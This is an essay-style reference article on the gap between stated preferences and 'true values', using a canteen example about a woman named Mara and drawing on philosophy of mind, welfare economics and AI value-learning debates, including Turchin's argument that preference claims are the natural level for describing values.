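# Stated preferences and the question of true values

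## What people say they prefer and what they are thought to truly value

A stated preference, or preference claim, is what a person says or writes when asked what they prefer or value. Surveys, interviews and ordinary talk produce many such claims, which anyone can record, compare and use to predict what the same person will say next. People who study choice and well-being usually treat a claim as imperfect evidence of the person's "true values". They disagree about what true values are, and it is uncertain whether any exist. The researcher Alexey Turchin has defended the view that claims are the natural level at which to describe values, and that whatever lies beneath them is doubtful.

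### Preferences, wants and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". As an evaluation, it differs from a belief about, say, which dish contains more salt. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, whereas "X is better than Y" can be meant impersonally. It is comparative, unlike judging something "good" or "wanted".

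People seldom use the word "prefer" in conversation. A waiter, for example, asks "Which would you like?" Hausman (2012) points out in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that we often ask about preferences by asking which option someone would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. A diner could answer "the steak" to one of these questions and "the lentils" to another without contradiction, so two preference claims that seem to conflict may only be answers to different questions.

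A revealed preference is the ranking of options that an observer infers from a person's choices. The observer needs only a record of the options the person had and which ones they chose, and doesn't have to ask the person anything.

A want, or desire, has a single object and shows itself in several ways at once. The entry on desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants tea. She finds it unpleasant to be without tea, she keeps thinking about it, and having some seems to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects are part of wanting itself and which only tend to accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, sorts the main answers into three groups, which hold that a desire is essentially something that leads to action, something bound up with pleasure, or something that makes a person open to learning from reward. The disagreement affects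 how to check a claim such as "I want to stop smoking", which could be false if wanting depends on what a person does but true if it depends on what the person would be glad about.

Values are broader than preferences. Schwartz (2022), whose theory is among the most influential in the psychology of values, describes them as desirable goals that hold across particular actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists hold something close to this view. Wanting soup today is not a value in that sense, though caring about one's health is. A talk on aligning AI, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, instead treats a value as a way of acting and describes it by what a person pays attention to while acting that way. For example, one honest speaker might watch for words that listeners could take more strongly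 than intended, while another might take care to back up statements with rigorous methods. Both would say they value honesty, but on this account they hold different values, each with its own "values card".

The last term, level of description, means a vocabulary for describing a system, with regularities of its own. One can describe a person at a lunch counter in terms of neurons, choices or claims, and a pattern that is clear in one vocabulary may be invisible in another. The choice of level is disputed. *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* suggests that models built on preferences describe human values at the wrong level of abstraction, and provisionally outlines a solution. Part of the trouble is deciding how general a preference should be. "I like cake better than cookies" covers too much, and people who hold several such general preferences can end up ranking things in a circle.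 "I like cake better than cookies at this precise moment" avoids this problem but does little to predict what the person would prefer in a new situation.

### Mara's lunches

Mara says she prefers vegetarian lunches. Her canteen offers one meat dish and one vegetarian dish, and the staff vary which comes first on the counter. Over ten working days, she chooses as follows.

| First on the counter | Days | Takes the vegetarian dish | Takes the meat dish |
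|---|---|---|---|
| Meat dish | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Vegetarian dish | 5 | 4 | 1 |

She regrets all four meat lunches.

By the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, X is at least as good as Y for a person who has chosen X when Y was also available. Mara has chosen each dish when the other was available, so by that rule she is indifferent between them. Counting her lunches instead favours the vegetarian dish six to four, but an observer who visited only on the days when meat stood first would count three to two in favour of meat. "She takes whatever comes first" fits seven of the ten days, one more than "she takes what she says she prefers". Ten lunches are far too few for that difference to mean much, but they are enough to show that her choices do not yet give a single ranking.

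Her conduct is more complicated than her claim, but her regret is consistent with what she claims. There are at least three ways to understand the relation between what she says and what she values.

One answer is that Mara values whatever she sincerely says she values when asked, so she does value vegetarian lunches. Her four meat lunches may help predict what she will eat tomorrow, but they do not show that she was wrong about her value, because on this view she has no deeper value to be wrong about. Anyone who gives this answer has to explain what "sincerely" means without assuming that an insincere speaker is hiding a deeper value.

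Most people who talk of true values assume instead that Mara's claim describes something deeper. The claim can then be accurate or inaccurate, and her choices and regrets become further evidence about the same thing. That thing might be a standing state of her mind that produces her words and, on most days, her choices. It might be what she would choose if the order of the dishes didn't affect her, or what she would want if she had full information and had thought the matter through calmly. Or it might be whichever of her conflicting wants she identifies with. People use "true values" for all of these, and they can differ. For example, Mara might identify with her wish to avoid meat but lose that wish if she learned more about nutrition.

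Mara's claim may also have partly created the value it describes. She may have had some reasons on each side (taste, habit, perhaps a worry about animals) but no settled ranking until she answered. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that people assign weights to their reasons in deciding, rather than finding them already attached. If stating a preference works the same way, Mara may regret the meat because it went against what she already valued, or because she had told people, and herself, that she was someone who eats vegetarian lunches. It would help to know whether she would have regretted eating meat if nobody had ever asked her.

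The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes kinds of incomplete preference, and the distinction separates the last two answers. Sometimes a person who cannot rank two options already has a ranking that reflection or observation would uncover. Sometimes the gap could close in more than one way, and nothing about the person determines which. Mara discovered her preference if she already had a ranking before she answered, and made it, at least in part, if nothing about her had settled the matter. The two cases would look much alike to an observer, since in both she hesitates and then says "vegetarian". She could also have preferences of both kinds, with her ranking already settled for lunch but open for much else.

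### Economists and philosophers

Economists ask what people prefer because they use preferences to measure welfare. Earlier economists had largely agreed that people act for pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should study only how people rank things. Preference then became the basic concept, and economists had to find out what people preferred.

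Governments still face this problem when they need to value something that has no market price. The UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), describes two main ways to do this using preferences. Analysts can infer a value from conduct, such as how much more people pay for houses near green space, or how much time and money they spend travelling to a park with free entry. Or they can ask people what they would be willing to pay. The health department uses surveys like this to value a quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length of life with health. The guidance tells analysts to rely on stated preferences only where they lack robust evidence from conduct, since survey answers are often biased or inconsistent and "may not reflect people's true preferences". This advice assumes that people have true preferences and that their conduct usually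 reflects them better than their survey answers do. That is far from obvious in Mara's case, because her conduct changed with the layout of the counter.

Philosophers of well-being have a different reason to ask which of Mara's wants count. On the desire-fulfilment theory, as *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets it out, what is good in itself for a person is getting what they want. Few philosophers accept that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, and the usual repair is to filter or refine the preferences first. Many preferences are also not about oneself. If Mara avoids meat for the sake of animals, satisfying her preference may do nothing for her own welfare, even though the preference explains six of her lunches. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both welfare and choice.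 Philosophers of agency ask which of a person's competing wants makes an action fully the person's own.

### Researchers on value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from what they say and do. Researchers need an account of values precise enough to build into a mathematical procedure, and they have proposed many. In *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed the work of 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019 and placed their theories on two scales. The first runs from simple theories, which reduce human values to a couple of drives such as survival and reproduction, to complex ones, which treat values as something like a web of associations between every concept a person has and reward. The second runs from "internalist" theories, in which values exist inside the brain whether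 or not anyone extracts them, to "behaviourist" theories, in which values appear only in behaviour such as choosing or approving.

Paul Christiano's position is near the behaviourist end. He proposes that a machine should estimate how highly a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and then take the action with the highest expected rating. This replaces values with approval, which is measurable. Gordon Worley, who is close to the opposite end, thinks that values arise from conscious experience and that part of them may stay hidden even from the person who has them. Robin Hanson thinks that most of the values people declare are rationalisations that hide a pursuit of status, and that people generally believe their own rationalisations. On that view, Mara's claim might be mainly an attempt to win her colleagues' good opinion.

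A proposal by Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots bears most directly on preference claims. They separate liking, wanting and approving, regard all three as mostly hidden, and look for an observable stand-in for each. They suggest facial expressions, body language or questionnaires for liking, revealed preferences for wanting, and stated preferences for approving. They also match each of the eight possible combinations of the three to a type of behaviour. In these terms, on four days Mara wanted the meat and approved of the vegetarian dish. If the proposal is right, her claim and her choices measured different things, so it makes little sense to ask which was more accurate.

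Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that several of the theories are internally consistent but incompatible with each other, and that neither consistency nor experimental support is enough to identify the correct one, because a rival may have as much of both. They call for a theory of how to choose among theories of value. Their conclusion is a fair description of the field they surveyed, but it is weaker as a reason to think that there is nothing to find, since some of the 22 theories addressed different questions. Christiano wanted a target that a machine could work towards, while Kaj Sotala wanted a psychologically realistic account of how people come to value things. Vanessa Kosoy's comparison with the sun also counts against too much pessimism. The sun's centre of mass is not perfectly defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still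 work with it well enough. The comparison may not hold for values, which Eric Drexler thought it seemed impossible to define in a way that people would generally accept.

### Whether to stop saying "human values"

In a November 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, Panickssery (2025) argued that the phrase hides the difference between what people prefer and what the writer thinks is morally good. Panickssery also argued that it leaves unclear whether the values are the writer's, most people's, or those of future people after reflection, and that it often brings in undefended assumptions, such as that everyone would come to value the same things given enough time and information. Panickssery recommended naming the people and the conditions, as in "the preferences most people share" or "the preferences they would have after reflecting", and saying "moral goodness"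 where that is what one means.

John Wentworth, another writer on the forum, replied that the vagueness is useful. Newcomers to AI alignment tend to rush into arguing about which values a machine should have. Wentworth thinks the hard part is how to point a mind at any target at all, and that a noncommittal word keeps the conversation on that problem. His second defence, which is more relevant to Mara, is that he often wants to talk about something in people that is not preference in the mathematical sense, nor goals, nor morality. Nobody can yet describe it properly, so he uses "values" as a placeholder until someone can. Panickssery accepted that the vagueness made sense as a strategy but objected that readers cannot know the writer's intention, and suggested "alignment target" instead. Wentworth agreed that this is often better when the subject is AI, though it does not help when the subject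 is people.

Panickssery seems to be right that the word "values" mixes fact and approval. People who want to align AI with human values rarely mean to include a serial killer's, as Panickssery remarked in another comment. LessWrong's index page *Human Values* combines the two senses by defining human values as the things we care about and would want an aligned superintelligence to look after. But the proposed switch from "values" to "preferences" is only a partial solution, because it doesn't settle which preference is meant. Another commenter asked whether "their own preferences" means a preference for going to the shop, for the food one expects to find there, or for something further back. Mara's claim has the same problem. She may prefer the vegetarian dish itself, or she may prefer fewer animals on farms and choose the dish only as a means to that.

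Calls for a definition continued after the exchange. In December 2025, Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposed a new theory for value learning, starting from the premise that machines will need at least a definition of "human values".

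## The argument that preference claims are the natural level for describing values

In an essay for LessWrong, Alexey Turchin argues that "human values" is a useful way of describing people but does not name a real object, and recommends that AI safety researchers replace the idea or at least use it very cautiously. Most of the essay lists assumptions behind the sentence "humans have values", such as that a person's values stay the same, that they are good, and that they can be separated from the rest of the mind. But Turchin thinks descriptions of values are not completely arbitrary, because they match something real at the level of what people claim to prefer.

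### The steps of the argument

Turchin starts by contrasting descriptions, which depend on the observer, with existing things, which do not. For example, observers can describe a mountain with several summits as one mountain, two or three, depending on how fine a model they use. By contrast, a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is) programmed into an artificial agent exists there however observers describe it, and the right procedure could recover it exactly.

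Turchin thinks that human values would exist in this stronger sense only if one could point to a region of the brain that holds them explicitly as rules, and doubts that the brain holds much of this kind beyond simple patterns such as the swimming reflex. Claims are supposed to escape the problem. Put in order, the argument is:

1. Some levels of description are not arbitrary, because at those levels the description matches reality.
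2. When a person states a preference, the claim unequivocally exists, at least at that moment.
3. Claims are easy to measure, and in some groups they are statistically consistent enough to predict later answers.
4. Nobody knows of a deeper level, one that produces the claims, that exists as unequivocally.
5. So values are best described at the level of claims.

Turchin calls the level of claims natural without quite saying that it is the best one, so the last step is partly a reconstruction.

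The premise about deeper levels concerns what people know, not what exists. The conflicting theories that Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed support it. In the passage on claims, Turchin says only that it is uncertain whether true values exist, but in the essay's conclusion Turchin goes further and denies that values are real objects.

Turchin also has reservations about claims. People asked to name their ultimate goals often improvise a respectable list, such as family and friendship, that predicts their behavior poorly. Someone who chose the questions and their order carefully could extract almost any value system from a person. Short claims also leave out most of what matters. "I like poetry" could come from someone who writes it for an hour a day or from someone who reads a little at weekends. Filling in the details would eventually mean describing the whole mind. Turchin even says that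 counting claims, rather than rewards in the brain, as a person's actual values is an assumption about what is important, not about facts. That concession weakens the argument, because its premises are all factual.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter claimed to care, in the end, only about suffering. Someone, apparently Turchin, replied that the commenter surely had other values, including staying alive, and that claims about values are not values. So the argument can't mean that people value whatever they say they value. The reply rejects the commenter's claim on the basis of the commenter's conduct, which makes sense only if people can be wrong about their own values. A more modest reading fits better, in which claims are the part of the subject that one can record before choosing a theory of values, and it remains open what they are evidence of.

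### When a pattern is real

The argument needs an account of what makes a level of description more than a convenience, which Turchin doesn't give. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives one in *Real Patterns* (1991). To explain in what sense beliefs are real, he starts with a simpler case, printed frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program prints each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots.

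The "bit map" of a frame describes it dot by dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). If the frame has only a little noise, a message that gives the rule and then lists the exceptions is shorter. As the noise increases, the list grows until the message is longer than the bit map. Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

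Observers often accept errors in exchange for simplicity. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and allows for many mistakes, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, so both patterns are real. *Computational Mechanics* summarises this trade as a large reduction in complexity for a small reduction in accuracy, and notes that Dennett's account lacks mathematical detail.

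Others have since added to the test. *Everett and Structure*, a paper on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, formulates "Dennett's criterion", under which the reality of a pattern depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. A zoologist can explain what a tiger does without knowing about its particles, which would add a great deal of irrelevant detail. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a system, because the regularity also has to persist when circumstances change in relevant ways. One such change for preference claims is the wording of the question. If a person's answers form a consistent ranking on one questionnaire and a different one on another, each ranking may reflect the questionnaire more than the person.

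Dennett then turns to people. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick comes towards them if we assume they see it and don't want to be hit. Predicting this by tracing photons and neurotransmitters would be hopeless. Dennett thinks beliefs and wants are real as long as talking about them lets us predict behavior this well. They don't have to be written in the brain, because many small causes can add up to an orderly pattern that none of them contains. If this is right, Turchin is too strict in requiring a brain region with explicit rules. Mara could really want to avoid meat even if no part of her brain holds that rule.

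### Three tests of naturalness

The word "natural" in the argument covers at least three properties: existing independently of the observer, supporting predictions, and being easy to measure. A level of description can have one without the others.

Preference claims are fairly independent of the observer. Mara said "I prefer vegetarian lunches", and a recording would settle any dispute about her words. A listener who knew no English would hear only noise, and *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests that for any abstraction, one could create an observer who fails to form it, just by giving that observer different senses. Dennett answers that such patterns exist even if some observers can't see them, which seems right. But his answer applies equally to Mara's choices, her heart rate and the canteen's receipts, so independence gives no reason to prefer claims to any of these. The person asking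 may also influence which claim Mara makes, even though it is a plain fact that she made it.

Something can also definitely exist without being useful. Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but it is useless to science. Mara's words are equally definite but, as with the mountain, the number of preferences they express depends on how finely one divides the preferences. "I prefer vegetarian lunches" could express one general preference or a separate preference about each dish on the menu.

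Suppose a survey asks someone to compare ten foods two at a time. There are 45 pairs, so recording the answers one by one takes 45 bits. If all the answers fit a single ranking, we can record just the ranking. There are about 3.6 million ways to rank ten foods, so this takes 22 bits. Each answer that breaks the ranking takes about six more bits to identify the pair. Three exceptions bring the total to 40 bits, and a fourth brings it to 46, so the ranking no longer saves anything (a cleverer code would do a little better). The claims of a reasonably consistent person therefore contain a real pattern by Dennett's definition.

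That pattern is in what the person says, and it may not extend to what they do. Listing Mara's ten lunches takes ten bits. "Vegetarian, except on these four days" takes more, because picking out one day in ten takes over three bits. "Whatever comes first" has three exceptions and doesn't save any bits either. Over a year, though, both patterns might be real, like Jones's and Brown's. Mara's claim predicts her regrets better, since all four lunches she regretted went against it. So how well claims do on this test depends on whether one wants to predict further claims, regrets or lunches. Turchin's evidence of consistency is about further claims, and most people who want to know someone's values want to know more than that.

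Preference claims are the easiest to measure. An observer can get a claim by asking one question but has to wait for a person to make a choice, and Turchin remarks that something like libido is hard to measure at all. This is a good practical reason to start with claims. But ease of measurement depends on the observer's instruments. The thermometer made temperature easier to measure without making it a more natural property, so the ease of measuring claims is little evidence that they are the natural level for describing values.

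### From the claim to the value

A larger gap in the argument is that the existence of a claim does not imply that a value exists at the level of claims. People report seeing ghosts, for example. Those reports clearly exist, are easy to collect, and in some groups may be consistent enough to predict further reports, but they do not show that ghosts exist at the level of reports. Similarly, Mara's claim would exist even if she were joking or repeating a slogan from a poster.

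A defender of the argument can answer that Mara is much closer to her own preferences than a witness is to a ghost, and that stating a preference may partly determine what it is. This could well be true, but it's an additional premise about what people do when they state preferences, and the argument doesn't include it.

Dennett gives another reason for caution. He and the philosopher Paul Churchland think that the processes behind speech are far more complicated than the sentences they produce, and that because words are discrete, they create "an appearance of definiteness and precision". A second set of frames illustrates this. In the original frame, black dots cluster loosely around five positions, without clear edges. A program then repeatedly places a narrow slit at random on the frame and changes every dot inside it to the majority colour. Bars with crisp edges gradually appear.

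Language may have sharpened Mara's mixed inclinations in the same way. If so, her claim is definite because it is put into words, and it doesn't show how definite her values are. This counts against the second premise, or at least against relying on it too heavily. Claims can still be useful, since Dennett thinks it can be rational to organise data by the simplest pattern even when there is good evidence that a messier process produced the data.

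### Valence as a rival level

Gordon Worley proposes valence, the positive or negative character of a feeling, as an alternative to claims as the natural level. Worley thinks valence is the only thing close to what people call values that looks like a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects a real division in nature.

*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley's longer case for this, relies on evidence that the philosopher Peter Carruthers collected. All emotional states, from orgasm to fear, seem to have some valence, and a single network in the brain seems to process it. The brain can apparently add and subtract valence from different sources, which gives it a "common currency" for comparing options that otherwise have little in common. Tylenol blunts grief and pleasure as well as physical pain, and a moderate pain can feel pleasant to someone who expected a worse one. Carruthers takes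 this to suggest one underlying mechanism.

Carruthers thinks that valence represents value, roughly as an animal's perception can represent about thirty dots on a screen without the animal having the concept of thirty. Worley objects that this explains something simple with something more complicated, and proposes that the brain constructs values out of valence. In Worley's model, many control systems in the brain each give a number *v*ᵢ(*x*) to a state of the world *x*, as the person perceives it. The brain combines these numbers into a total *P*(*x*), and the person prefers *x* to *y* when *P*(*x*) is greater than *P*(*y*). For Mara, one signal might come from the smell of the meat, another from her unease about animals, and another from the effort of reaching past the first dish. The total could favour meat at the counter and vegetables when a colleague asks her about lunch.

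The model would explain why claims and choices differ without treating either as the true one. It has limits, most of which Worley admits. It describes preferences at an instant, not lasting ones. It assumes a complete ordering of possible worlds, which no brain could compute. The proposal also depends on future neuroscience confirming that values arise from valence.

Valence would pass the test of independence if the brain has a single system for it, but this is disputed. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) reports widespread disagreement about what valence is, with some philosophers locating it in the content of a mental state, others in an attitude towards that content, and others in the state's role in the mind. *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* argues that the evidence casts doubt on how much valence predicts, and that the notion hinders scientific understanding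 more than it helps. Measurement is even harder, because many poorly understood systems lie between neurons and anything people would call a value, as *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* acknowledges. Valence therefore does not yet refute Turchin's premise that no deeper level exists as unequivocally as claims do, though developments in neuroscience could change that.

A critic of Worley's proposal accepted that the brain plausibly uses a single currency to rate most decisions, but denied that this currency is what people mean by values. The same event in a computer can be described as electric charge moving or as a video game being played, but someone who wants to know the rules of the game has to study the game. On this view, values belong to a higher level than valence, where one can talk about preferences, tastes and intentions. *Valence & Normativity* suggests why the two are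 easy to confuse. It describes valence as a number that the brain assigns to a thought, and argues that to the person having the thought, the number seems to belong to the thing the thought is about. Mara would then experience the vegetarian dish itself as better, and say so.

### Too many natural abstractions

Looking for one natural level at which to describe values may be a mistake. *Take 4* in the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022) is about "natural abstractions", ways of summarising the world that are so easy to learn and so widely useful that most sensible agents would have them. Some researchers hope that "human values" is one of these. If it is, a machine that learned to model the world would already have nearly the same concept of human values as people do, and its designers would only need to point to that concept.

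Steiner objects that people have many abstractions that they call "human values", each belonging to a different way of talking about people. If none of them is natural, the plan fails. But if one is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and they might even shade into each other. The designers would then have to be much more careful about which one they were pointing to. The claims in Turchin's argument could therefore be a natural level without being the only one. Choices and feelings may be natural too, and showing that a natural level is also the best one would need a separate argument.

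*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning systems favour it and the more simply an efficient model of the world can represent it. The post starts from "ideal values", the subset of human values that we would, if fully informed, be happy for powerful systems to pursue. It guesses that the most natural abstraction is a minimal model of what lies behind them. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, since what we would like a machine to pursue is not what it would naturally learn. Another asked what use the minimal model would be. One answer, given without an argument, was that a powerful system could safely pursue it.

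The idea that naturalness comes in degrees is reasonable, and it means one level of description could in principle be more natural than the rest. But that level isn't obviously preference claims. The post's own candidate is something that several models of human values have in common, which sounds more like a deeper level than a collection of statements. Nobody has measured how strongly learning systems favour any of the candidates, so for now both sides are guessing at the ranking.

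A similar difficulty arises in the philosophy of science. James McAllister points out that data contain many patterns, and criticises an earlier theory for not explaining how to tell which of them are evidence of something in the world. Dennett also accepts that there are many patterns. He imagines Jones and Brown again, this time interpreting a woman called Ella. They attribute somewhat different beliefs and wants to her, and sometimes make different predictions, even about matters of life and death. Each is right often enough to do well, and neither can use their mistakes to improve. Dennett thinks that in some cases like this, there could be no deeper fact that settles which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs. That supports Turchin's doubts about true values, but it doesn't privilege what Ella says about herself.

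### The robot with a hard-coded goal

One participant in a debate about value learning argued, roughly, that if a person's values can be described in many ways, there is no such thing as that person's values. They compared human values to rational approximations of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still, but none of them is the *true* rational approximation. Which one to use depends on how much precision one needs. The comparison is a good one for models of values, but all three fractions approximate a definite number, which is awkward for a sceptic about true values.

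The other participant replied with the example of a robot into which an engineer hard-codes a utility function and a model of the world. The robot's goal is no more visible at the level of atoms than a human value is. Someone who describes the robot as an electronic circuit may attribute one goal to it, someone who reads its low-level code may attribute another, and its subsystems may contain feedback loops with their own apparent goals. Yet "the utility function the engineer hard-coded" refers to one definite thing. That phrase specifies the level of description, even if it would take some work to say exactly which physical features of the robot correspond to the function.

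The example shows that a system can have a definite goal even if observers can describe the system in many ways. It is the same kind of case that Turchin used as his standard of real existence, an agent with a programmed utility function. Even there, an observer could find several goals by looking at different levels. So even if observers can describe Mara's values in several ways, that doesn't prove that she has none beneath her claims.

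It also doesn't prove that Mara has true values. The robot's goal is definite because an engineer wrote it, and we can identify it from that history without first deciding how to interpret the robot's behaviour. Nobody wrote a utility function into Mara, so someone who says that "Mara's true values" refers to something definite has to explain what makes those values definite.

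## What a person does in stating a preference

People usually take one another's word about what they want. If a colleague says she is yearning for plum pudding, nobody asks for her evidence. Philosophers call the speaker's special standing first-person authority. Victoria McGeer, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), describes it as a default presumption that a sane, sincere and attentive speaker is right about her own mind. Listeners can overrule her if the rest of her behaviour is strong evidence against what she says, but they also need some explanation of how she came to be wrong.

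Turchin argued for the level of claims without explaining what people do when they state preferences, and first-person authority also depends on what they do. A speaker might be reporting a state she has found by looking inward, expressing that state, making up her mind, or helping to form the value she names. These accounts differ on how a sincere claim could be false, and therefore on whether a person's true values could differ from what she says they are.

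### Looking inward

On the most familiar view, Mara looks into her mind, finds a preference for vegetarian lunches and reports it. In modern versions, she doesn't need to look, because an unconscious mechanism detects her preference and causes her to believe she has it, much as another mechanism lets her know where her arms are without looking. In both versions, the preference exists before she notices it and would be the same if she never did.

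If a stated preference reports an inner state, "I want tea" is false when the speaker has no such want, perhaps because she has mistaken boredom for it. "I value honesty" is easier to get wrong, because honesty matters in many situations and the speaker looks inward in only one. Any such claim could differ from the speaker's true value, just as any thermometer could give a wrong reading. On this view, the UK Treasury has good reason to worry that survey answers may not reflect true preferences.

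The philosopher Richard Moran criticises the view that people know their own minds through an inner sense in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Suppose a woman's inner sense never errs and misses nothing, but she can't affect what it shows her. She might conclude that she should stop eating meat and then find her appetite for it unchanged. She knows her own mind only as a telepath would. Moran thinks something is badly wrong with her even though her reports are flawless, so there must be more to first-person authority than accuracy. An inner sense could also, in principle, work on other people's minds, so it doesn't explain why people have this authority only over their own.

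Even so, people sometimes find out what they want. Moran describes a man who notices that he feels something like jealousy when a certain woman is with other people, and infers that he has feelings for her. This is a discovery, and he could be mistaken. But he relies partly on evidence about his own behaviour, so a friend who watched him closely might have worked it out sooner.

### Expressing the state

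An avowal is a first-person statement about one's current state of mind, such as "I have a terrible headache". In *Speaking My Mind*, Dorit Bar-On argues that a person who makes an avowal directly expresses that state as well as reporting it. Someone who reaches for the teapot shows that she wants tea, and saying "I want tea" shows it in much the same way. She didn't first work out that she wanted tea, which would explain why asking for her evidence seems out of place.

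If Mara says "I want tea" and a friend tells the waiter "She wants tea", they seem to be making the same claim about Mara. This makes it hard to accept the older expressivist view that avowals, like winces, are neither true nor false. Bar-On therefore allows that avowals are true or false in the ordinary way. *How to Be an Expressivist about Avowals Today* defends a bolder view, that for an avowal to be true is just for it to be a genuine expression. Part of its case is that people can disagree over winces too, as when a referee suspects that a footballer is faking.

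An avowal can therefore be wrong. Mara might say "I want tea" out of habit when she gets to work, then realise that she doesn't want any. There is little room for error, though, because a sincere avowal is normally prompted by the want itself, not inferred from evidence that could mislead her. This account fits wanting tea better than valuing honesty. A want for tea is present when she speaks and can prompt the words, but whether she values honesty depends mostly on what is true of her on other occasions, and it isn't clear what "I value honesty" would express beyond momentary approval of it.

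Philosophers also disagree about whether expression explains how people *know* their own minds. Bar-On and Crispin Wright debate this in *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (2023), where Bar-On defends her account and Wright prefers a pluralist one. Some kind of pluralism is attractive for preference claims because the tea and honesty cases are so different.

### Making up one's mind

People settle the question "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. This is called transparency. The philosopher Gareth Evans gives the example of being asked whether you think there will be a third world war. You answer by thinking about the world, not about yourself.

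Moran explains transparency by the part people play in forming their own attitudes, and extends the idea to desires. "I don't know what I want" can mean that the speaker has a definite desire hidden from her, or that she is still deciding between the options. If she is still deciding, looking inward won't help, because she has to form the desire before she can know it. When someone asks Mara what she would like for lunch, she may think about lentils, animals and the long afternoon ahead. Her answer is then closer to a decision than a report, although once she has decided, she knows what she wants and can tell other people.

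Such a claim can go wrong in two ways. Mara may be mistaken about the lentils, in which case her preference has a poor basis but she still has it. Or she may judge the vegetarian dish better and still want the meat. Moran thinks the match between judgement and desire is an ideal, and that falling short of it is a kind of impairment. A gap between them therefore comes from a failure to govern one's wants, not from a failure to observe them. "I value honesty" fits this account well, since people naturally decide whether they value honesty by considering what is good about it. "I want tea" fits less well, because a craving can persist whatever one concludes about the merits of tea, as a phobia can persist after one learns there is nothing to fear.

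Moran says that "authority" here could mean either that a person knows best what she thinks or that what she thinks is up to her. He makes a good case that it is up to her. O'Brien finds it less clear how, on Moran's account, this gives people knowledge of their own minds. The question matters to people who collect preference claims in surveys because they need Mara's answer to be correct, and the fact that her lunch is up to her doesn't guarantee that.

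### Forming a value by stating it

McGeer agrees with Moran that people shape their own minds, but thinks that reaching a conclusion is often only the first step in doing so. Desires are complex dispositions to think, feel and act, and these don't all develop at once. People use what they say about themselves as resolutions and reminders. Others hold them to what they say, so they learn to keep their words and actions consistent. When the two conflict, they can apologise, explain, take back the claim or change their behaviour.

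Moran thinks that someone who has to produce a desire in herself by training, or by enlisting her friends, remains passive towards it. McGeer replies with the example of the Reverend Farebrother in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, who has resolved to help Fred Vincy marry Mary Garth, though he secretly loves her himself. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He confesses this to Fred, partly to make the temptation harder to give in to. It would be strange to say that his wish to help wasn't really his because he needed this support. Likewise, if Mara asked a colleague to steer her past the meat, her preference for vegetarian lunches would still be her own.

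On this view, one lie doesn't refute "I value honesty", as long as the speaker admits it or tries to do better. The claim fails when she neither acts on it nor withdraws it. Mara's regrets count in her favour after ten lunches, but would count for much less after a year of changing nothing.

Charles Taylor argues in *Self-interpreting animals* that how human beings understand themselves is part of what they are. He thinks articulation, which is putting an unclear feeling or concern into words, can change the feeling. Carrigan (2024), in *Seeing my response under the new description allows me to experience it*, quotes an example from Taylor's book *Cosmic Connections*. Someone takes his anger at another person's action for moral indignation, then sees that he was really bothered by how bad it made his own inaction look. Once he sees this, he feels differently. Articulation is more likely to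 change a preference for honesty than a preference for tea, because it takes some vocabulary to value honesty as something more than not getting caught, while even a toddler can want a drink without having words for it.

Ruth Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* gives the will a larger role. Suppose Harry is $50 short for a Broadway ticket. Chang points out that you may have a reason to give him the money if he is your friend or child, but not if he is just anyone. A promise gives a person a reason because a rule about keeping promises already exists. Chang argues that the kind of commitment lovers make works differently, because the commitment itself grounds their special reasons.

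The same power matters in hard choices, where, as Chang (2017) puts it, reasons run out. The options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A person can then create a new reason by committing to one of them. If the two dishes were on a par for Mara, "I prefer vegetarian lunches" could announce such a commitment, and there would be no earlier preference for her to misreport. Her statement would be false only if she hadn't committed herself and was still doing what Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on making difficult life decisions* calls drifting. But people can commit themselves silently, or say the words without committing, so even here the statement is only evidence of the commitment that creates the value.

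### Lies, self-deception and creeds

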